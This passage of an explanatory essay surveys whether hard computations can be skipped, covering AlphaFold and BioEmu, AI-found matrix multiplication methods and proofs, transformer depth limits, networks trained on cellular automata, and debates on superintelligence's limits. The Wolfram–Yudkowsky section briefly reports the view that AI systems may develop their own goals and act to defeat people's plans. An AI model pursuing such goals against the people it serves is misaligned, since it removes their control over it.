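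Natural proteins differ from these chains. A random chain tends to have many unrelated shapes with nearly the lowest energy, and it would get stuck in one of them. Proteins that get stuck are useless or harmful, so evolution has favoured sequences in which most steps towards the folded shape also lower the energy. A real molecule built to encode a very hard packing problem would presumably not find its best fold quickly either.

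#### The folded shape without the path

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence and the sequences of its evolutionary relatives. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous, so the two tend to change together across related species. A neural network trained on known structures converts these patterns into positions for the atoms. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. Its accuracy falls considerably when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences.

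A simulation of a protein's atoms advances about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time, so it takes 5 × 10¹¹ steps to follow a protein that folds in a millisecond. AlphaFold can often predict the folded shape in minutes on one graphics processor, and its running time doesn't depend on how long the protein takes to fold. But it doesn't predict the path to that shape, which a simulation also shows. In 2022 Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane examined the intermediate shapes that structure-prediction programs generate and found them a poor guide to how proteins fold.

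Folded proteins also keep moving, and many work by switching between shapes. BioEmu, an emulator that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, generates a sample of a protein's shapes, and each should appear about as often as it does in the real protein. Its training data included predicted structures, more than 200 milliseconds of simulated motion and over 500,000 measurements of protein stability. On one graphics processor, BioEmu produces thousands of shapes an hour, whereas simulating one millisecond of a protein's motion on similar hardware would typically take years.

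BioEmu predicts free energy, which determines how often a protein takes each shape, with errors of about 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of this size changes the ratio between two shapes by a factor of about five. For a protein that is folded 99 per cent of the time, BioEmu might therefore predict anything from about 95 to 99.8 per cent. This is accurate enough for many purposes, but not all.

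The shapes also come in no particular order, so BioEmu doesn't show how a protein gets from one to another or how long it takes. Timewarp, a 2023 system also from Microsoft, does learn to jump forward in time, by up to a billionth of a second at once. It was demonstrated on fragments of two to four amino acids, which are far smaller than a protein.

### AlphaEvolve and 4×4 matrices

AI systems now also search for algorithms, and matrix multiplication has been their main test. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. The ordinary method takes n³ multiplications for n by n matrices. That is eight for 2×2 matrices, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven.

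For example, the top right entry of the product is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen computes it as a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. This also takes two multiplications, but he reuses each result in another entry. The method still works if the entries are themselves matrices, so we can apply it again to multiply the blocks of a larger matrix. Doubling the size then multiplies the work by seven, so the work grows as about n^2.81. A 4×4 product takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

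*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind system that reduced the number of multiplications used to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers to 48. A user supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores programs. Language models propose changes to the code, and the system runs each new version and builds on those that score well. AlphaEvolve used this process to develop a search program, which found the 48-multiplication method. The system tackled 54 matrix sizes, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that it matched the best known method for 38 of them and improved on it for 14.

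Anyone can check such a method by multiplying out the formulas and comparing the result with the ordinary product. A participant in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, a forum for users of proof-checking software, did this with a standard algebra program. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) then removed the need for complex numbers. It also mentions that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve. A commenter in *New 4x4 algorithm found* pointed out that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but that they don't work when the entries are matrices, so they can't be applied to ever larger blocks.

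The practical gain is small. As matrices grow, the new method reduces the exponent in the operation count from 2.807 to 2.792. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that takes about 7.4 × n^2.792 operations, including additions, while a well-known variant of Strassen's method takes about 6 × n^2.807. By these counts, the new method uses fewer operations only for matrices with more than about a million rows.

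### Is the best possible exponent 9/4?

The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices can approach. It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be 2. By 2025, decades of work had brought the best upper bound to 2.371339. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, by Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, lowered it to 2.371177. About three fifths of this tiny gain came from an optimisation method that the researchers designed, and the rest came from AlphaEvolve's changes to it.

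OpenAI broke this record two months later, on 2 October, with a proof, produced by one of its models, that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The reduction was about 750 times as large as the one in August. The proof showed that methods approaching this speed exist but did not construct any. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an independent proof that constructs them. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that other mathematicians have since extended the bound to other number systems.

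On 24 November, OpenAI released a second proof, which is meant to show that no method can do better. If it is correct, the exponent is exactly 9/4 and the common expectation of a faster method was wrong. That would be the opposite of Kolmogorov's mistake, which was to expect no shortcut where there was one.

Maier explains that the argument starts by supposing some method beats 9/4. One could then use that method to compress certain networks that test whether the words in a list are all different. Repeated compression would make these networks smaller than a separately proved minimum, which is a contradiction. The argument takes up most of a 111-page paper and relies on other new papers that OpenAI released the same day.

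OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This version covers only methods that use addition, subtraction and multiplication, while the paper's theorem also allows division. As of 30 November, Maier knew of no independent run of the check and no public assessment by a specialist. Unlike the well-established upper bound, the lower bound is therefore still a claim, though it has more support than an ordinary unreviewed paper.

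The claimed lower bound on matrix multiplication is weak for small matrices. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports the bound as n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n×n matrices. For 4×4 matrices that is only 12, while the best method uses 48. The bound exceeds an older one of about 2.5n² only for matrices with more than about 600 rows.

### AI-found proofs

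AI systems have also proved theorems that are not about algorithms. These results show how much can remain to be found in a problem after experts have searched for decades. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns loops in networks and had been open for more than half a century. Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, called the proof surprisingly short.

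Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes a companion paper in which nine mathematicians commented on the counterexample's correctness and importance. The code repository *Erdos90*, by plby, contains a formal proof in Lean.

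The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it on 20 November 2026 after about six weeks of work with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Lean experts confirmed the code states the right theorem and adds no unproven assumptions, and that several independently written programs checked the reasoning. Nobody yet understands the whole argument. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the mathematician James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much it relies on new concepts and how much on existing techniques.

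Alpöge and Claude also claim a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which, if correct, would turn some existing methods into proven shortcuts. One example is Gary Miller's fast 1976 test for whether a number is prime, because the proof that it works for every number assumes the hypothesis is true.

Other results have weaker support. On 10 November, five physicists invited by OpenAI accepted its proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists published about a million lines of Lean but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. OpenAI claimed less in its paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow than in the announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI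 publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers, none of them formalised in Lean, after a sign error was found.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* news page includes two recent claims about shortcuts. One is an OpenAI paper with a new kind of algorithm for linear programming, in which the number of operations doesn't depend on the size of the numbers in the problem. The other is Anthropic's claim to have found theoretical weaknesses in codes designed to resist quantum computers. Neither is established until specialists have checked it.

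#### How often they succeed

Headlines report AI systems' successes, so readers learn little from them about how often the systems fail. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 an agent from Google DeepMind solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5 per cent), for a few hundred dollars per problem. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 interesting and difficult problems that were still open in August 2026. They required proofs in Lean and gave each AI system a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, or two problems.

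These rates are low partly because other people and systems had already solved many of the easier problems. Larger budgets or better models may raise the rates. Still, most open problems that AI systems attempt remain unsolved.

### What past successes suggest about Rule 30

The long failure to find a shortcut for Rule 30 now looks like weaker evidence that none exists than it would have before Karatsuba, or even before 2025. Specialists can miss a short proof for fifty years, and the best bound on a central problem can fall by 0.12 in two months after falling by less than 0.001 in several years. The strength of the evidence depends on how many people looked and what methods they tried, and far more people have looked for faster ways to multiply matrices than for faster ways to predict Rule 30.

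However, the successful methods all exploited structure in their problems. Karatsuba and Strassen relied on being able to rearrange products and sums without changing the result. Satisfiability solvers benefit from the way engineers design circuits, and AlphaFold benefits from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Nobody designed Rule 30, no process selected it for being easy to predict, and its patterns don't superpose as those of Rule 90 do. Random satisfiability formulas may be a closer comparison. Decades of work have helped with formulas that have solutions, but much less with proving that others have none.

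A shortcut for Rule 30 could also be modest. If an algorithm reduced the work of computing the nth centre cell from order n² to order n^1.585, as Karatsuba's did for multiplication, it would be about 300 times faster at a million steps but still too slow to settle Wolfram's prize question.

Ingenuity cannot overcome a proved lower bound, but each bound applies only to certain methods or certain questions. Haken's theorem limits solvers that reason by resolution, and a solver that can count avoids that limit. The time hierarchy theorem applies to every method, but only in the worst case.

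Greater intelligence might also make it possible to prove new lower bounds. If checking confirms OpenAI's second proof, an AI system will have shown that the search for faster methods, after more than fifty years, can't get below 9/4. The proof's technique doesn't carry over directly to Rule 30, because it counts arithmetic operations in formulas that must work for any input numbers, whereas a program that predicts Rule 30 can examine individual bits and use any pattern in them.

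## What neural networks can and cannot skip

Training a neural network automatically searches for patterns that could help predict a process, including patterns no person would notice, and directly tests whether the process can be skipped. In one pass, data goes through a fixed number of layers, each using the output of the one before, so the network takes the same number of serial steps to predict step 10 of a cellular automaton as step 10,000.

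If such a network always gave the right colour for step 10,000, it would show that finding the colour doesn't require computing the 10,000 steps one after another. The network might still do more arithmetic in total than a simulation, because each layer performs a huge number of operations at once. It could not have stored all the answers, because a table for even 20 steps of an elementary rule would need about two trillion entries.

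If the network fails, the process may have no shortcut, the network may have too few layers, or training may not have found settings that would let the same network succeed.

### The limits of a single pass

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer represents each symbol of its input as a list of numbers, and each layer updates all the lists at once. An operation called attention gives each list a weighted average of information from other lists, and a small network then transforms each list separately.

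Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a shallow circuit of *threshold gates* can do the same work as a transformer. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The proof assumes that, for an input of n symbols, the transformer stores each number with order log n digits. Adding up n such numbers then takes only a few layers of gates, however large n is. Since the transformer has a fixed number of layers, the circuit has a fixed depth. TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits of these gates can solve with a polynomial number of gates.

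Such circuits can determine whether the number of 1s among four digits is odd. One layer of gates tests simultaneously whether there are at least one, two, three and four 1s, and each gate outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. The first output minus the second plus the third minus the fourth is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. For 1011, this gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the number is odd. A million digits would need a million gates in the first layer, but no additional layers.

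Most complexity theorists believe that no P-complete problem is in TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can predict t steps of Rule 110 in one pass for every t and every starting row. The assumption is unproved, but it is safer than assuming that P and NC differ, because NC also allows circuits whose depth grows with input size.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their result concerns exact answers to large enough problems, so a transformer may solve small ones easily. The result also concerns the worst case. It has no consequences for Rule 30, because nobody has proved that predicting Rule 30 is P-complete.

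*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* predicts that machine learning will need more serial steps, not just more parallel computation, to make progress on many important problems, including physical simulation, planning and mathematical reasoning. The paper compares many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that takes the same total work. Extra processors help with the easy puzzles, because many blanks can be filled in independently, but not with the hard one, where each blank depends on others.

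The paper makes two large concessions: a parallel method may handle most cases that occur in practice, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Weather emulators, for example, cover six hours in one pass because forecasters don't need the exact state of the atmosphere.

### Writing out intermediate steps

A language model can take more serial steps by writing them down as a *chain of thought*. It produces one symbol at a time, and each new symbol becomes part of the input for the next pass, so 1,000 symbols require 1,000 passes in sequence. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can. In effect, the transformer can write down the output of one gate at a time and look up earlier outputs when it needs them.

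In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal found that letting a transformer write out intermediate steps adds little power if the number of steps grows like log n, where n is the length of the input. P-complete problems then remain out of reach if the usual assumptions hold. A number of steps proportional to n adds real power. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes that with a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that proofs of this kind typically make the transformer imitate a Turing machine, keeping track of the tape in the symbols it writes. This method is a form of simulation, and the computation it requires grows with the number of steps.

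A neural network also needs a lot of computation for each step. Running Rule 30 for 1,000 steps from one black cell produces about a million cells. A model with ten billion parameters performs roughly 20 billion arithmetic operations for each symbol it writes, so it would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations to write out the run. An ordinary program needs only a million cell updates. The model could write and run that program instead, but that would also be simulation.

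Sending data through the same layers repeatedly also adds serial steps without adding parameters. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such loops can replace the same number of written steps in any deterministic computation.

### Long processes with few states

A shallow network can carry out some long processes. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied *finite-state machines*, which read a sequence of symbols and update a state that has a fixed number of possible values. One such machine has two states, even and odd, and changes state whenever it reads a 1. On the input 1101, it starts at even and goes to odd, even, even and odd.

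A transformer needs only one layer to get the final state. Attention averages the four digits to get 3/4, which means there are three 1s. The layer's small network then only has to classify three as odd. This works because the order of the digits doesn't affect the result.

When the order of the input symbols matters, Liu and colleagues use another method. Each symbol acts as a small table that lists the next state for every current state. Two consecutive tables combine into a single table of the same size. Combining neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on, reduces 100 symbols to one table in seven rounds. The number of layers therefore grows only like log T for T symbols. For a large class of machines, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length.

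We could combine the steps of a cellular automaton in the same way, but the table would need an entry for every possible row, and a row of 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible colourings. Rule 90 avoids this problem because its combined steps can be described briefly as jumps to the left and right. Nobody knows a similarly short description for a large number of Rule 30's steps combined.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training finds these solutions. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs reached an accuracy above 99 per cent. Training used at most a million sequences, far too few for the networks to memorise the answers. But training was unstable and results varied widely between runs, so it could fail to find a solution even when the network was large enough to represent one.

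The solutions also became less accurate on sequences unlike those used in training. A network that had learned the even–odd machine from sequences with equal chances of 0 and 1 made more errors when the share of 1s changed. A random sequence of 100 digits nearly always has between 35 and 65 1s, so the network had seen almost no examples from which to learn that 90 is even. It also did badly on longer sequences. Transformers trained to write out the state after each symbol, and to attend mainly to recent symbols, kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

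### Training on the Game of Life

In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram describes training a network on 32 million runs of one cellular automaton, each 64 cells wide. The network, which had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, had to predict the second half of a run from the first. It was usually right where the behaviour was simple, but only "vaguely right" where it was complicated, and more training seemed unlikely to help much.

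Wolfram expects AI to help people find pockets of reducibility, but he finds this result unsurprising, given irreducibility. The result also fits the other two explanations, however. He describes only one network and one rule, so we can't tell whether a deeper network would have done better, or whether this one would have succeeded on a rule with a known shortcut.

Experiments on the Game of Life show that training can fail even when a network is deep enough to compute every step and needs no shortcut. Life's rule can be written directly into a small *convolutional* network, which applies the same calculation to every neighbourhood of the grid. Stacking n copies gives a network that computes n steps exactly. But in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020), Springer and Kenyon found that such networks could not reliably learn even one step through training unless they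 were much wider than the computation requires.

*Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the smallest possible networks never learned three or more steps of Life. The paper suggests that Life's unpredictability is the likely reason. But a network large enough to represent three steps can carry them out, so the problem more likely lies in training. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) supports this explanation by arguing that changing the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its combined inputs, makes a single step much easier to learn.

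### Skipping one, two or three steps

In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) tested transformers of different depths on automata with 20 cells. Each automaton followed one of about 4.3 billion possible rules that depend on five neighbouring cells, and the test used only rules that were absent from the training data. After seeing ten rows, a transformer with four layers had to predict a later one. It got 96 per cent of the cells right in the next row, 80 per cent two steps ahead, and less than 75 per cent three or four steps ahead.

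When Burtsev supplied the rule as part of the input, the network's predictions one and two steps ahead became almost perfect, but accuracy three and four steps ahead was still only about 75 per cent. This suggests that the network's main difficulty was something other than finding the rule. He then trained networks of different depths to predict all four rows at once, which gave them room to store the intermediate rows. Predicting further ahead required more layers.

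*Beyond Memorization* (2025) used the same kind of automata but counted a prediction as right only if every cell in the row was correct. Its four-layer transformer did well only at predicting the next row.

| Steps ahead | Share of rows entirely right with four layers, *Beyond Memorization* | Layers needed for accurate predictions, Burtsev |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% | 2 |
| 2 | 40% | 4 |
| 3 | below 25% | 7 |
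| 4 | below 25% | 10 |

In *Beyond Memorization*, widening the network made little difference, but adding layers considerably improved predictions two and three steps ahead. Predictions four steps ahead remained poor even with 16 layers. This network only had to produce the final row, whereas Burtsev's ten-layer network also had to produce the rows in between. The two studies used different kinds of transformer and measured accuracy differently, but the contrast suggests that 16 layers were enough for four steps and that the network didn't learn to use them.

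Training the four-layer network to write out each row in turn fixed most of the failure. The network then got more than 90 per cent of rows entirely right up to four steps ahead. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, rewarding accurate final rows without showing the network the rows in between. The network could write any working before its answer, and it learned to predict three steps ahead.

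None of these predictions required a shortcut, because a deep enough network can apply a rule four times. The failures are therefore evidence about depth and training, not about irreducibility.

### Thirty-two steps of Rule 110

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions further ahead. A four-layer network read four unrelated rows of 24 cells, one row at a time, and then had to give the first cell of each row after t steps of Rule 110. It could not look back at the rows when it answered, so it had to do most of the computation while reading them. Accuracy fell rapidly as t increased. At t = 32, it was about 10 per cent, not much better than the 6 per cent expected from guessing all four cells.

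The researchers then let the network process each row several times before moving on. Accuracy rose to about 20 per cent with two passes and above 30 per cent with three or four. The extra passes reused the same layers and the training data didn't change, so the additional serial steps helped. Lee and colleagues stress that they compared the networks on a fixed amount of training data, and they don't claim that the simpler one could never learn the task.

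The poor results don't rule out a shortcut for these predictions. There are only about 17 million different rows of 24 cells, so a lookup table of that size would give every answer immediately. The training data contained roughly 200 million rows, enough to include each possible row about 12 times on average if they were chosen at random.

### Failures without any skipping

*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) tested networks that did not have to skip any steps. The automata ran on an 8 by 8 grid, and each cell's next colour depended on its current colour and its number of black neighbours. After seeing eight frames, a network predicted the next eight one at a time, using each prediction as input for the next. A run counted as correct only if all 512 predicted cells were right.

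On rules absent from the training data, a convolutional network got 96.3 per cent of cells right but only 18.9 per cent of runs. A small transformer got 25.8 per cent of runs right. Its success rate rose to 99.9 per cent when Guo and Liu gave each position its neighbourhood from the previous frame, so that every situation was stored together with its outcome. Another design that paired situations with outcomes got every test run right with only 2,600 parameters, while a standard transformer with 6.6 million did not. The original networks already had access to this information but failed to learn how to use it.

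Guo and Liu also tested *diffusion models*, which start from noise, as GenCast does, and refine all eight future frames together. One of these models completed 42.2 per cent of runs of the Game of Life. When they made it finish each frame before starting the next, without retraining, it completed 99.9 per cent. The model had evidently learned the rule, but it needed finished intermediate frames to apply it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* proves a related limit: if the network inside a diffusion model can only solve problems in TC⁰, the whole model can only solve problems in TC⁰, however many times it refines its output. But the theorem concerns problems of growing size, so it doesn't explain a failure on eight frames of a small grid.

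### Language models as simulators

*Beyond Memorization* also gave large language models an elementary automaton presented as a game. Seven friends sit around a table, and each raises a hand or not depending on what they and their two neighbours did in the previous round. After seeing five rounds, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the next round correctly in about 72 per cent of cases and four rounds ahead in about 69 per cent. The true scores were probably higher, because the program that extracted the answers from the model's text was right only about 80 per cent of the time. The small decline suggests Gemini had more trouble finding the rule than applying it repeatedly. In a harder version with 20 friends and rules that depend on five people, no model got more than 10 per cent right.

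Errors also accumulate when a model carries out many steps. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found that the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 models fell almost linearly as they predicted game states further ahead. In *LongReasonArena* (2025), each tenfold increase in the number of steps lowered the accuracy of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by about the same number of percentage points.

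Some models predict the result of a long list of actions much more reliably than others. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) asked models for the final state of a small grid world after a list of actions. For lists of 26 actions or more, Kimi-K2.5 was right 93 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 77 per cent, while Llama and Qwen models were right 5 to 18 per cent of the time. If Kimi-K2.5 made independent errors at a constant rate, 93 per cent over 26 actions would mean about one error in 360 actions, and it would get about 6 per cent of 1,000-action lists right. A better model could reduce that error rate without using any shortcut.

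The models may have scored highly without simulating every action. Liu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can track moves left and right along a line with a wall at each end, however many moves there are. A model could therefore have skipped some of the work in a grid world, but it could not do so in the same way for Rule 30.

### How a network could reveal a shortcut

A network's failure on Rule 30 would be stronger evidence that the rule has no shortcut if the same network succeeded on rules that have one, though it could also fail on some of those. Under Rule 90, a cell at step 64 depends on only two starting cells, while a cell at step 63 depends on 64, because the number of starting cells doubles with each 1 in the step number's binary form. A shallow circuit can compute either cell by checking whether an odd number of the relevant starting cells are black. But training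 would probably find two relevant cells much more easily than 64. If a network learned step 64 and failed at step 63, the cause would be training, since both steps have a shortcut.

If adding layers or writing out intermediate steps fixes a failure, the original network was probably too shallow, although both changes can also make training easier. If the network works with parameters set by hand, as it does for the Game of Life, the failure came from training. Failures alone can't establish the remaining explanation, that no shortcut exists.

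A success would be much more informative. If the starting row is random, a guess at the colour of a later cell of Rule 30 is right half the time. A network with a few dozen layers that predicted cells at step 1,000 with even 60 per cent accuracy, on rows it had never seen, would be using some structure that nobody knows about. Researchers could then examine the network to identify that structure.

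## The argument that greater intelligence does not help

If Rule 30 has no structure that would let a predictor skip steps, then no neural network can find any, however clever it is. Several writers apply this reasoning to minds in general, including a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any person at almost every intellectual task. We can state their argument in four steps:

1. Some systems that matter to people are computationally irreducible.
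2. No predictor, however intelligent, can find the outcome of an irreducible system with much less work than running it.
3. Greater intelligence helps a predictor only by finding structure to exploit.
4. So greater intelligence improves the shortcuts and heuristics for the reducible parts of the world, and leaves the rest as hard to predict as before.

Some people also conclude that a superintelligence would have only limited power over the world. Besides the four steps, this conclusion requires the premise that power depends mainly on predicting irreducible systems. Someone who rejects that premise could accept every limit on prediction and still fear a superintelligence.

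### Who makes the argument

Wolfram comes closest to making the argument in this form. In his 2024 essay on AI and science, he wrote that to jump ahead of a system we would have to be "infinitely smarter" than it, and that an AI has to compute its predictions just as we do. A year later, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he considered a brain with 100 trillion neurons, about a thousand times as many as ours. He thinks brains manage to act in an irreducible world by exploiting its pockets of reducibility, and that a bigger brain could hold more of these pockets in mind. It might use millions of concepts, where human languages have about 30,000 common words, and so model the world more precisely, but it could not overcome irreducibility.

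This leaves room for very large gains, because nobody knows how much of what people care about lies in pockets of reducibility. In *Stephen Wolfram On AI And Irreducible Complexity*, Pollack reports Wolfram telling the physicist Brian Greene that even a superintelligence must face the limit set by computational irreducibility. Pollack adds that this limit may mean very little in practice for AI's effects on human life.

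In *Universal Limits on Intelligence* (2026), Raye argues more broadly that if P ≠ NP, problems such as scheduling and planning are hard for every possible reasoner. A superintelligence could have better heuristics for these problems but could not change how hard they are. Yet Raye expects that better use of the computers already on Earth could produce enormous amounts of new knowledge.

Other writers reach similar conclusions from limits that have little to do with irreducibility. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that a simulator is only useful if it matches the real world closely enough, and that building one takes a lot of real-world data. He was replying to a reader, Isaac King, who had suggested that an AI could become superhuman by practising in a simulated world because the physical world,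 like chess, follows simple rules.

Lee's main example is Waymo, the driverless car company. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, yet when Lee wrote, the cars still had trouble following directions from police officers. Simulating an officer accurately would require simulating a brain. Lee also noted that Waymo did not yet carry passengers on freeways without a driver. Waymo began offering such rides to the public in November 2025, after driving many more real miles, which fits Lee's view that simulation needs data from the world.

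In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argued that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. He illustrated this elsewhere with pinball. Each time the ball hits a round pin, a small error in its predicted position grows several times larger. If the error grows fivefold at each bounce, an error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres after 12 bounces, or about 2.4 centimetres, which is nearly the width of the ball. Heninger likewise concluded that nobody could predict the ball's path for more than about a dozen bounces.

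In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple tools. Their reason is *irreducible error*, the error that remains however good the forecasting method is. For example, nobody can do better than 50 per cent at calling a fair coin. This is very different from computational irreducibility, because anyone can learn the outcome of an irreducible computation by running it, whereas no amount of computing removes irreducible error.

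Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* discusses a study that supports their view. In the study, 160 teams used detailed data on several thousand families to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades. The best models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. This is good evidence that the methods of the time could find little more in those data, but other data might be more informative.

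| Who | What limits prediction | What could extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfram | The work of running the system | Faster computers |
| Heninger | Errors in measuring the starting state | More precise measurements |
| Timothy B. Lee | Too little data to build an accurate simulator | More trials in the real world |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Information that forecasters don't have | Better information, where it exists |

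### Wolfram's debate with Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He and Wolfram debated for more than four hours in MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024). According to the podcast's summary, Yudkowsky argued that people don't know how to align AI systems with human values and that the systems may develop their own goals. Wolfram acknowledged some risk but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily pursue goals the way Yudkowsky fears.

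Wolfram returned to irreducibility throughout the conversation, according to New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024). He also said he had long been used to computers smarter than he is, and that he regards the universe as smarter too. People already live with much that they can't predict, such as the weather, but Yudkowsky is concerned about systems that, unlike the weather, might act deliberately to defeat people's plans.

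*thoughts after the wolfram and yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's post, describes how the two men slowly found common ground by discussing systems that steer towards goals. One commenter tentatively suggested that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are subject to irreducibility. That seems right, because his argument requires an AI to be much better than people at achieving its goals, which it could be while still unable to predict most things. Another commenter recalled Wolfram saying at the end that he "could be convinced".

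A 2008 essay by Yudkowsky contains a more direct reply. He pointed out that he could not predict the chess champion Garry Kasparov's moves but could confidently predict that Kasparov would beat a weak player. He and Nate Soares made the same point with a chess program in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. No existing computer can calculate a chess game to its end from the opening position, but a player can win without doing so. It only has to keep choosing better moves than its opponent, and it sees each reply before choosing its next move.

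In *this aged well liron reacts to a16z*, Shapira sets out to rebut Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who said that "the only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe." In *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering* (2025), Shapira also disagrees with Bryan Cantrill, a co-founder of the hardware company Oxide, who argues that physical engineering is too complex for any AI to do better than teams of human engineers, because success depends on teamwork, character and resilience. Cantrill's claim is not about computation, so it could be true even if every engineering problem had a shortcut.

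### Which systems qualify

The second premise is true by definition. If a predictor found the outcome of a supposedly irreducible system with much less work than simulating it, that would show that the system was reducible. We therefore can't apply the premise to the weather, an economy or a war until someone shows that the system in question is irreducible.

The first premise is true in a weak form. People depend on computers, and the time hierarchy theorem proves that no fast method answers every question about what a universal computer will do. But writers who use the argument usually mean natural and social systems, and nobody has proved that any of these is irreducible.

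Raye includes history, turbulence and ecology among irreducible subjects. He relies on a result associated with the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, that almost all strings of digits have no description much shorter than themselves. The result follows from counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ possible descriptions that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a description.

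This result covers all possible strings, most of which look like coin tosses, and doesn't show which kind nature produces. It also concerns the length of a description, not the time it takes to work out what the description implies. For example, the first million rows of Rule 30 can be described briefly by the rule, the starting cell and the number of rows, but there may be no shortcut for computing them.

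Pollack counts weather and turbulence as irreducible because they are chaotic, but a chaotic system can still have a shortcut. The logistic map with r = 4 is chaotic, and an exact formula gives its value at any step without computing the earlier ones.

Whether a system counts as irreducible also depends on what we want to know about it. Casado may well be right that nothing smaller than the universe could reproduce all of it, but hardly anyone needs that. Engineers designing a jet engine need to know whether the blades will overheat, not where each eddy of air will be, so they can simulate typical flows instead of the exact one. If a fault appears in one run in a hundred, the probability that 300 random runs will show it at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

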